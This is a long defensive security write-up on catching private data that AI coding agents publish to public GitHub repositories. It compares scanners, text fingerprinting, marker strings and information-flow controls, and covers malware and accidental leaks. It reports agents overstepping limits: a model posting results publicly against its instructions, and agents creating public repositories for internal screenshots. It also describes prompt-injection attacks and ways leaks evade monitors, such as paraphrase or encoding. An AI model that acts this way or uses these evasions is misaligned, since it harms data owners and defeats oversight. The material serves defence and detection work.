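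All of these figures are for ordinary mistakes in code. Nobody has published the MCP scan's recall on credentials that a prompt-injected agent tries to post, but there are two reasons to expect it to be lower. First, the agent may put the credential in a comment or issue, and *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) points out that most detectors were built for source code. Second, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported in April 2026 that researchers had got altered credentials past GitHub's scanner.

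### What a blocked call reveals about the session

When the MCP server blocks a call, the defender learns that the agent had a credential and was about to make it public. This is more specific than an alarm about an unusual number of reads, but it doesn't establish that anyone attacked the agent. At one secret every two seconds, about five million appear in public code in four months, while the Radware census found 43 hidden attacks, 19 of them aimed at secrets. The two counts cover different kinds of text, but they differ so much that most blocked calls are probably accidents. A scanner with excellent precision for credentials can therefore have very poor precision for prompt injection.

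The calls around the block help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence in the session | Accident more likely | Injection more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Where the credential came from | A file the agent had to edit | A repository or setting the task did not involve |
| What the agent read beforehand | The user's own files | An issue or README by a stranger |
| Where the text was going | A repository the user named | A page that only the stranger's text mentioned |
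| What the agent did next | It removed the credential and carried on | It tried to publish the same material elsewhere |

The last row is available only if the session continues after the block. Letting it continue is risky because the agent learns from GitHub's explanation why the call failed, and if it is still following planted instructions, it may switch to a channel that nobody scans. A gateway can limit this risk by holding all later public writes in the session until someone has reviewed the first three rows.

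When a contributor bypasses a block on a code push, GitHub emails the people who watch the repository's alerts, even if the contributor marked the credential as a false positive or a test value (GitHub, 2022). If the agent has read a stranger's issue in the same session, the bypass is a much stronger warning than the block was. The user may only have clicked through another prompt, as most developers did in Anthropic's test, but even then the credential is now public.

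If an injection looks likely, the owner should replace the credential even though the block worked, because the agent may already have sent it somewhere else. Revoking an exposed secret by hand takes around 40 days on average, according to GitHub. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Some issuers revoke exposed credentials themselves. Vercel, for example, automatically revokes any of its tokens that GitHub finds in a public repository.

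Defenders who can't handle every alert often start with credentials that an automatic check has confirmed are active. GitGuardian calculates that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because many can't be checked automatically, such as a database password that works only inside the company's network. When an agent is blocked, the evidence in its session is therefore a better guide to urgency than the validity check alone.

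Investigating a leak can cause another. During its cleanup, GitHub had to ensure that its staff didn't paste the secrets they were removing into new issues, and it redacted the values before passing cases on. A monitor should likewise record the credential's type, source and destination, but not the credential itself.

Someone should also review what the agent published before the block. GitHub's scan found no credentials in those writes, but they may contain other private data.

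## Matching public writes against private text the agent has read

Salaries, plans and source code have no fixed format, so a credential scanner can't recognise them. A monitor with a record of what the agent read can compare each public write with that text. It can also search the write for a string the owner planted in the private files, or hold every public write that follows a private read, whatever it says.

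Suppose an agent reads a private README of 1,000 words that contains the sentence "The project lead earns 84,000 euros a year and will get a raise in March." The agent then opens a pull request on a public repository, in one of two versions:

- Copied: "This game has one maintainer. The project lead earns 84,000 euros a year and will get a raise in March."
- Paraphrased: "This game has one maintainer. Its head developer makes 84,000 euros annually, with more money coming in spring."

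Both versions publish the salary.

### Overlap in runs of words

Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, developed a way to find near-copies among millions of web pages. A program removes punctuation and capital letters from each document and splits the rest into overlapping runs of *k* words. The containment of one document in another is the share of its distinct runs that also occur in the other. Applied to a leak, this becomes:

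*containment = runs of the public write that occur in private text read this session ÷ all runs of the public write*

With *k* = 4, the copied version has 20 words and therefore 17 runs. Twelve of these, from "the project lead earns" to "a raise in March", also occur in the private README. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of the README shares no runs with the pull request.

| Pull request | Matching runs | All runs | Containment |
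|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 12 | 17 | 71% |
| Copied, with "makes" instead of "earns" | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| Paraphrased | 0 | 15 | **0%** |

Changing one word affects up to *k* runs, so the small edit removes four matches but leaves plenty of others. The paraphrase shares only "84,000 euros" with the private sentence, which is too short to match. With *k* = 2, one of the paraphrase's 17 runs would match, but so would harmless phrases such as "in the".

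Broder also defines resemblance, which is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the two documents combined. It is a poor measure for leaks because a short copy from a long private file scores low, here 12 ÷ 1,002, or about 1%. Containment has a similar weakness when the public write is long. If the copied sentence were part of a 500-word pull request, containment would be only 12 ÷ 497, or about 2%. A monitor should therefore also raise an alarm for a long unbroken match, whatever its share of the write.

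### Winnowing: which fingerprints to keep

A monitor that checks writes against many long files needs a compact record of those files. It can hash each run of words and store only some of the hashes, called fingerprints. Broder's method for estimating containment, the share of one document that appears in another, keeps a sample, such as all hashes divisible by a chosen number. He warns that the estimate is error-prone when one document is very short and the other is much longer, which is usually true of a comment and a source file.

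Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, choose the fingerprints so that a sufficiently long copy can't slip through:

1. The program hashes every run of length *k*, in order.
2. It moves a window across the list, covering *w* consecutive hashes at a time.
3. It keeps the smallest hash in each window. If several are equally small, it keeps the one furthest to the right.

Neighbouring windows often have the same smallest hash, and the program saves space by storing it only once. For example, 17 is the smallest hash in both (77, 74, 42, 17) and (74, 42, 17, 98).

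A passage of at least *t* = *w* + *k* − 1 words shared by two texts fills a whole window in both. That window contains the same hashes in each text, so the program keeps the same hash from both and finds the match. Schleimer and colleagues count characters, but the argument is the same for words.

With *k* = 4 and *w* = 5, winnowing is guaranteed to find every shared passage of eight words or more. If a copy of the 15-word salary sentence says "makes" instead of "earns", 11 consecutive words still match, so the program is certain to find it. Winnowing keeps about 2 ÷ (*w* + 1) of the hashes, here one third, so the README needs about 330 fingerprints. Keeping only hashes divisible by three would take the same space but miss an eight-word passage about 13% of the time.

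The guarantee doesn't apply to a paraphrase, which may share no passage of that length. GitHub also warns that a hijacked agent could encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The encoded text would not match the private text either.

Renamed variables in copied code are easier to handle. One of the inventors of winnowing has run MOSS, a plagiarism detector used mainly on students' programs, since 1997. Schleimer and colleagues found that replacing every variable name with the same placeholder and raising *k* by one worked as well as a more elaborate method. They say users have never reported a false match caused by two different runs with the same hash, but they found that a slightly smaller *k* produced many obvious false alarms. The right value depends on the type of document, so a company would have to test *k* on its own harmless writes.

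### Licence headers and text that is already public

MOSS looks for copying, but a leak monitor has to find copied text that is private. Much of the text in a private repository isn't private, because the repository may contain open-source libraries, standard licences or documentation that the company has already published.

Suppose a harmless pull request consists of "This game has one maintainer" and a 100-word licence that also appears in the private repository. Of its 102 runs of four words, 97 match, so its containment is 95%, higher than the 71% for the copied salary.

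The monitor can correct this by removing every run that occurs in a collection of known public text before it calculates containment. The harmless pull request then has no matches among its five remaining runs, while the copied salary still matches on 12 of 17. MOSS does something similar with material that a course instructor has handed out, fingerprinting it under a special label and ignoring any match with it.

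The collection should include standard licences, the open-source libraries the company uses and the company's own public repositories. It should contain only text that was public before the session began. Otherwise, an agent's first leak would enter the collection, and the monitor would ignore the same text in the next write.

### Marker strings

The owner of a private repository can also plant a string that should not appear anywhere else, such as 32 random hexadecimal digits in a comment at the top of the README. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so a coincidental match is practically impossible. If the string appears on a public page, it almost certainly came from that file or a copy of it. Using a different string in each file also makes it possible to identify which one leaked.

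A match is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a moderate containment score, but it doesn't show who copied the text or why. An employee may have pasted the file into a public issue, or the company may have published the repository and forgotten to remove the marker.

The marker can expose a leak only if the agent copies it. In the salary example, neither version of the pull request includes it. If an agent copied 15 consecutive words from a random place in a 1,000-word README, the chance of including a single marker would be about 1.5%. Adding markers to every paragraph would raise that chance but make the file unpleasant to read and edit.

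In GitLost, the agent posted the contents of a private README in a comment, so a marker in that file would probably have appeared too. The Pacman pull request contained selected facts about the owner, so a marker inside the private files would probably not have appeared in it. A decoy repository with an invented name might have worked better, because the planted issue asked for a list of all the author's repositories. If the agent had listed the decoy, its name would have been the marker.

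A gateway can search each write for markers and block any write that contains one. The company can also search public pages for markers, which may reveal leaks through channels the gateway doesn't cover. By then the text is already public, but the company knows which file to investigate.

### Labelling the session

A Hacker News commenter suggested labeling the session "tainted" after a private read. A monitor that does this can hold every later public write without comparing any text. It would hold both versions of the pull request regardless of wording, but it would also hold a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake and contains nothing private.

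The number of false alarms depends on how often agents read private text and then write publicly for harmless reasons. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 sessions contained a private read followed by a public write, including all 10 attacks. The label would stop the leaks in all 10 attacks, but only 5% of its alarms would be real. At five minutes each, the 190 false alarms would take a reviewer about 16 hours.

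Information-flow control refines this rule by also recording whether the agent has read text that an attacker could have written. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data:

- The confidentiality label lists who may read it.
- The integrity label says whether it is trusted or untrusted.

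Anything the agent produces from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ana and Ben can read one repository, and Ben and Cem can read another, only Ben may receive text based on both.

A program checks these labels before each call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a tool that sends data out can run if at least one of two conditions holds:

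- The agent decided on the call without having seen untrusted text.
- Everyone who will receive the data may already read it.

The salary pull request fails the second condition because the public isn't allowed to read the private README. If the agent has read a stranger's issue, the pull request also fails the first condition, and the program blocks it or asks a person. If the user asked the agent to publish the salary and the agent has read only trusted text, the call can go ahead. The label separates a disclosure the user wanted from one a stranger may have caused, but it doesn't stop an agent that has read only trusted text from publishing private data by mistake.

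### How FIDES keeps untrusted text from the planning model

If every stranger's comment made the whole session untrusted, an agent could do little on GitHub without approval. FIDES therefore separates the model that plans the work from the text that might mislead it. An agent that has to repair a broken link reported in a public issue could work like this:

1. It requests the issue. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
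2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the issue and extracts the correct web address into another variable.
3. The planning model passes that variable to the tool that edits the file, without seeing its contents.

This follows the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. An instruction in the issue to open a private README never reaches the model that chooses the calls. A malicious issue could still make the model that reads the issue extract a wrong address, so the policy may also have to require trusted arguments.

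If the planning model needs the answer to decide what to do next, it can ask the second model a yes-or-no question, since a one-bit reply leaves little room for an instruction. It can also open the variable and read everything, but the session then becomes untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An undefended agent carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded. AgentDojo still counted three successes, which the researchers examined by hand and rejected. The cost was a large drop in completed work, as the share of harmless tasks completed in each part of the benchmark shows:

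| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, no hidden text | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text helped in every part except travel, where many tools were allowed to run in an untrusted session and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

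The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company using GitHub would not have this advantage, because it would have to choose the labels without knowing where the next attack will be.

Even with correct labels, FIDES controls only the data that goes into a call. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may still infer something from them.

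### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, to give untrusted text even less influence. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another, without tools, processes untrusted data. The plan is a Python program. A custom interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call.

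To fix the broken link, the program would read the issue, extract the address and open a pull request. A stranger's text in the issue could change the extracted address but couldn't add a step that reads a private repository.

That strictness is a problem when the user asks the agent to "address the open issues", as in the Pacman session. The right steps depend on the issues' contents, and Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on results the agent obtains while running it. FIDES can still open the variable and continue, with more approvals.

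Papers differ in how they describe CaMeL's effect on task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which considers injections that pass from one agent to another, calls the loss in performance "comparatively modest". Kolluri and colleagues say that systems of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL, complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks.

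### Fewer approvals in the 2026 systems

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. Tests usually let the undefended agent act freely, whereas real products often require a person to approve each consequential call. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. With the model o3-mini, they obtained these AgentDojo results:

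| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | **59.1%** | About 17 |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted text once, so the user can approve a to-do list of ten jobs instead of ten separate calls. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. So if the agent has read untrusted text that the user hasn't endorsed, each public write that contains private text still needs its own approval.

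*APPA* (2026) tries to prevent one untrusted text from giving the whole session a low-trust label. In one of its test tasks, the agent replies to a public forum thread in a separate branch and then files an internal ticket from the main session, which does not take on the thread's label. Reading private files in a separate branch might similarly let the main session keep writing in public, as long as the branch returned nothing private.

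FlowSeal combines labels with a comparison of meaning. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a system for personal assistants that hold private records and receive requests from other people. A program outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It uses fixed rules to track private records and classify the destination. When necessary, it also uses a separate model to check whether the proposed text discloses any of those records. That model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so a manipulative request there can't influence it directly.

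FlowSeal could, in principle, recognise that "makes 84,000 euros annually" discloses the salary, and let a harmless spelling correction through. In tests with eight kinds of attack, Shim and colleagues found that FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival. Their work did not cover prompt injection, so these figures don't show how FlowSeal would perform against a planted issue.

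### Labels in GitHub's own tools

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for GitHub that apply these ideas to the attack from the Pacman session. An optional feature of GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". An experimental version of Copilot's command-line tool combines the labels as the agent works. Once the agent has read both untrusted and private text, the policy prevents it from posting publicly on its own.

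These labels are coarse. An agent that prepares a pull request on a public repository has to read some of that repository, which makes the session untrusted even if the company's own staff wrote every line. In practice, the policy would then often work like the simple rule that holds every public write after a private read. The labels can also err in the opposite direction. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's words get the trusted label.

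So far, the command-line tool covers only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product targeted in the GitLost attack, labels data from private repositories and tracks where it goes, but GitHub Next says the product does not yet block leaks to unauthorised destinations.

### Combining text matching with labels

The methods make different mistakes, so a company can use one to make up for another.

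| | Text overlap | Marker strings | Session label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied salary | Finds it | Finds it only if the agent copies the marker | Holds it |
| Paraphrased salary | **Misses it** | **Misses it** | Holds it |
| Common false alarm | Shared text missing from the public collection | A marked file that the company published itself | Any harmless public write after a private read |
| Text the monitor needs | Private text or its hashes | The markers | None |
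| Human approval | For doubtful matches | Rarely | For every held write |

The company can use the session label to decide which writes to hold, and the other two methods to help a reviewer judge them. A marker or a long copied passage is enough to block a write without waiting for a person. Finding no match isn't enough to release one, because the paraphrased salary produces no match either. To release writes automatically, the company would have to compare their meaning with the private text, as FlowSeal does, and accept that the comparing model sometimes makes mistakes.

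For the remaining writes, the reviewer needs details as well as an "Approve" button. Microsoft suggests that the dialog show where untrusted data came from, what the agent is about to share and who would gain access to it. In the salary example, the dialog could display the private sentence beside the pull request. This might improve on the low refusal rate in Anthropic's test, but Microsoft reports no measurements.

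Text overlap has the greatest storage risk. Storing hashes avoids keeping a second readable copy of the private files, but a hash doesn't protect a short, predictable phrase. Anyone who obtained the hashes could hash "earns 84,000 euros a" with each plausible salary in turn and see which one matched. A keyed hash, which can't be calculated without a secret key, reduces this risk. Deleting the hashes at the end of the session also helps, but the monitor then can't detect private text that the agent saved in its notes and published in a later session.

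### No published trial on public repository writes

No published trial appears to measure how well any of these methods catches private text in agents' public writes to repositories. The closest is Kolluri and colleagues' test of Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with a simulated GitLab site. Planted text diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 29.2% of the 48 GitLab cases, depending on the model, and never diverted Prudentia. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which Prudentia could do without reading any untrusted text. The test also measured only whether the agent was diverted, so it gives no recall figure for leaked private text.

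A company could test the monitor in a small trial on its own records. It could take harmless public writes that followed private reads, add staged writes that copy or paraphrase the private text, and count how many of each kind the monitor stops. The harmless writes would have to come from real work, because the number of false alarms depends on how much text the company's private and public repositories share.

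## Private data in public repositories without prompt injection

Private text can end up on a public page without anyone hijacking an agent. Malware can publish a developer's files through the developer's own account, and an agent can publish them by mistake while doing what its user asked. Both have happened on a large scale since 2025. As of September 2026, Cross had found no confirmed attack like GitLost outside the demonstration.

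### The Nx packages of August 2025

Nx is a set of tools for building software. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx there, which stayed available for four hours. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, one of the project's GitHub Actions workflows executed commands that the attacker had put in the title of a pull request, and this led to the theft of the token Nx used to publish its packages. This injection attack did not involve a language model.

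When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected the computer's environment variables and its GitHub and npm tokens. It then created a public repository in the developer's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. The security company Wiz found that this exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different secrets that researchers had verified. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker chose public repositories to avoid being exposed, since this method doesn't require the attacker to have a server.

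The script also tried to use the victims' AI tools. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their permission prompts turned off, and asked for a list of files that might be worth stealing. This often failed, as Wiz found in a sample of the victims:

- Only about half of them had such a tool installed, and some of the tools had no credit or no valid login.
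- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it may open stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI search led to stolen data in less than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files exposed in the sample contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, so the script's direct collection of tokens caused most of the damage.

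A rule that looks for a private read and a public write in the same agent session would have missed this leak, because the AI tool only searched for files and a separate script uploaded them. The tool's trace would still contain a useful clue, a prompt that the developer never typed. Running that prompt counts as direct injection, but the script also published tokens from computers with no AI tool.

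GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of 27 August, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), but the files had already been public long enough to be copied. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left about 5% valid.

Before that, attackers had used some of the tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) gives a count of 10,767. From 31 August, two more users' accounts published over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

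Changing a repository from private to public publishes everything in it without sending any of the text again, so a monitor that examines only outgoing text can't detect the change. The monitor has to treat the change itself as a public write.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

Three weeks after the Nx attack, on 16 September 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) named Shai-Hulud began to infect other npm packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that the same group was probably responsible and got into more projects with tokens from the Nx attack that nobody had replaced. Shai-Hulud also made private repositories public, but it sent secrets to an outside server through GitHub Actions workflows, which a monitor that watched only for public repositories would have missed.

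A second version spread in November and posted stolen credentials in new public repositories. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, these repositories all had the description "Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming". The malware ran before an infected package had finished installing, so it could avoid scanners that check packages later.

Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reports that Wiz researchers saw about 1,000 new repositories every 30 minutes. Gurucul's *“Shai-Hulud” worm compromises npm ecosystem in supply chain attack* puts the total at over 25,000 repositories tied to roughly 350 users, while the security company ReversingLabs counted more than 27,000. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that new repositories were still appearing more than six days after the news broke on 24 November.

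Unit 42 also found that the malware tried to install a workflow that would let the attackers run commands on the infected computer by opening a GitHub discussion. In a log, this could easily be mistaken for prompt injection, because an outsider posts text and a company computer then acts on it. Here too, however, the computer runs the text as code, without a language model.

### What GitHub can see and what an employer can see

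GitHub can look for bursts of new public repositories across all accounts. In November there were about 71 per affected user on average, so a rule that examined each account separately could have raised an alarm. That rule would have failed in August, because most victims had only one new repository, and developers create those all the time. Wiz's sample of leaked files from August contains 250 cases from 225 users. The August burst was visible only by comparing accounts, more than a thousand of which created repositories with nearly the same name within about a day.

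Once someone has identified the first few cases, a shared name or description makes the rest easy to find. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that GitHub advised organisations to look for new repositories whose names began with `s1ngularity-repository-`. This search should raise very few false alarms, but it will miss the next attack if the attacker picks another name.

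Wiz recommends that organisations search their audit logs for the name, but it found that the Nx attack often left traces in users' own repositories, "outside of organization logs or visibility". Strumpflohner therefore tells developers to check their own GitHub account's security log.

| Event | Where a defender can find it |
|---|---|
| New public repository in the organisation | Organisation's audit log (`repo.create`) |
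| Organisation's private repository made public | Organisation's audit log (`repo.access`) |
| One user clones many of the organisation's repositories | Organisation's audit log (`git.clone`) |
| New public repository in an employee's personal account | Employee's security log and public profile, but **not** the organisation's audit log unless the company manages the account |
| GitHub revokes a leaked credential that had access to the organisation | Organisation's audit log (`org_credential_authorization.deauthorize`, with `github-staff` as the actor) |

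The last event can alert a company to a leak in an account it can't monitor. Companies tended to miss other warnings. The Nx team opened issues in the leaked repositories to notify their owners, but the information did not reach the owners' employers. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, the vast majority said they had not known about the attack's effect on them.

### Screenshots that agents published by mistake

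On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported that over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations were on public GitHub pages. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces the leaks to agents trying to finish an ordinary job, with no attacker involved.

In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, so the agent needed to show reviewers before-and-after pictures. GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a web browser, and the agents were working from the command line. Some agents therefore put the pictures in a public repository, where the reviewers and anyone else could open them.

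At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing screen that showed a utility company's records. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, and descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5. The task was to change the colour of a header in a private version of Minesweeper and show the result. The agent explained that reviewers would see broken images if the pictures stayed in the private repository, because GitHub fetches images for display without logging in. It then created a public repository for the pictures. Glow considers this reasoning representative of many affected organisations, though a single reproduction can't establish that.

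The totals are hard to check. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders downloaded any. In about a third of the organisations, developers ran gitshot, an open-source tool for publishing screenshots. The upload method in the other cases is unknown. Developers can run gitshot without an agent, so they may have uploaded some of the images themselves. The totals also don't show how often agents make this mistake, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled safely.

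On 1 September 2026, GitHub reduced the original obstacle by adding an option to its command-line tool for attaching files to pull requests, issues and comments. According to Mynavi News, agents can use the option too, but they need write access to the repository, and it doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. An agent with an older version of the tool, or with a saved skill for public uploads, may keep uploading files publicly.

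OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models posted results to a public GitHub repository against its instructions.

### Why text scanners miss images

Glow warns companies not to rely on scanners alone because "they read text, not pixels". A person can read an account number in a screenshot, but the file stores the colours of pixels rather than the digits as characters. A search of the file for credential formats, copied passages or marker strings would therefore find nothing, even if the screenshot showed an entire private README.

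A monitor can run optical character recognition on an image to extract its text, then apply the usual checks. This works less well than scanning the original text because one misread character would make a GitHub token fail its checksum or prevent an exact match with a marker string. Some private images also contain no revealing text. For example, a screenshot of an unreleased feature may have only a few ordinary button labels.

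Glow reports that in 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. Some were attached to releases (packaged versions of a project), so the repository's file list looked empty. Glow advises companies to start with the people who commit to their private repositories, include former employees, and check releases and gists as well as files.

If the session is labelled, the monitor doesn't need to read the image. Once an agent has worked on a private project, the monitor can hold any attempt to create a public repository or upload a file to one. The label has to cover screenshots of a program running on the developer's computer, because taking one involves no request to GitHub. The monitor also needs the agent's trace, or another record from the computer, since commands that the agent runs there may bypass a gateway. The manufacturer could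 see its leak through neither a gateway nor a record from the computer. The agent ran on a laptop outside the company's GitHub organisation, and the images were still online when Glow got in touch, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026).

Holding every such upload would cause false alarms, for example when a developer of private software asks an agent to publish a screenshot for a product announcement. A reviewer can usually judge a picture in seconds, but nobody has published figures on how many pictures reviewers would have to check.

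### How to tell the causes apart

A check on the write can stop a leak whatever its cause, provided the write passes through the check. But blocking the write doesn't identify the cause, and the right response depends on the cause. After an injection, someone has to remove the planted text before another agent reads it. After a malware infection, the owner should assume that the attacker has every credential on the computer. After a mistake, the company needs to change the agent's settings and provide a safe way to do the same job.

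| What to look up | Injection | Malware | Agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that made the write | The agent | An install script or an outsider's program with a stolen token | The agent or a tool it started |
| Prompt that started the agent's session | From the user or the team's workflow | None, or one the user never wrote | From the user or the team's workflow |
| Text the agent read before the write | An outsider's text that led to the disclosure | Usually irrelevant | Nothing from outside that explains the write |
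| Recent package installations | Usually irrelevant | An affected version | Usually irrelevant |
| Published material | What the outsider's text asked for | Tokens, environment variables or whole repositories | Something the task needed, such as a screenshot |
| Similar leaks elsewhere | Other agents that read the same text | Many accounts with the same repository name or description | Colleagues whose agents use the same tool or skill |
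| Network address and software | The agent's usual ones | Sometimes unfamiliar | The agent's usual ones |

An investigator can start by identifying the program that made the write. If the agent's trace is complete and doesn't include the write, something else made it. In the second phase of the Nx attack, for example, Wiz found that the requests came through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address, and from a simple Python script. The investigator can also check the computer for traces of particular malware. Strumpflohner advises Nx users to look in their shell's start-up files for an added command that shuts the computer down.

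If the agent did make the write, the investigator has to determine whether an injection or a mistake caused it. Not finding an obvious malicious instruction is weak evidence of a mistake, because planted text can look like an ordinary bug report or setup guide. It would help to rerun the task in a test environment without the outsider's text, much as AttriGuard reruns a step with the text reworded. If the agent still tries to publish the private material, the outsider's text probably wasn't the cause. The investigator should repeat the test several times because models vary from run to run.

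Investigators need to preserve the evidence while limiting the damage. Strumpflohner tells victims to delete suspicious repositories or make them private, then revoke the command-line tool's access and replace their tokens. Making a repository private is better for the investigation because its name, creation time and contents remain available.

One leak can also have several causes. The malicious AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found was written to make an agent install malware, so an investigator who looked no further than the infected package would leave the file in place for the next agent. The original cause may be weeks older than the leak. A company whose private repositories became public in the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 might find no injection and no new infection on its computers, only a token that the Nx malware had stolen from one of its developers in August.
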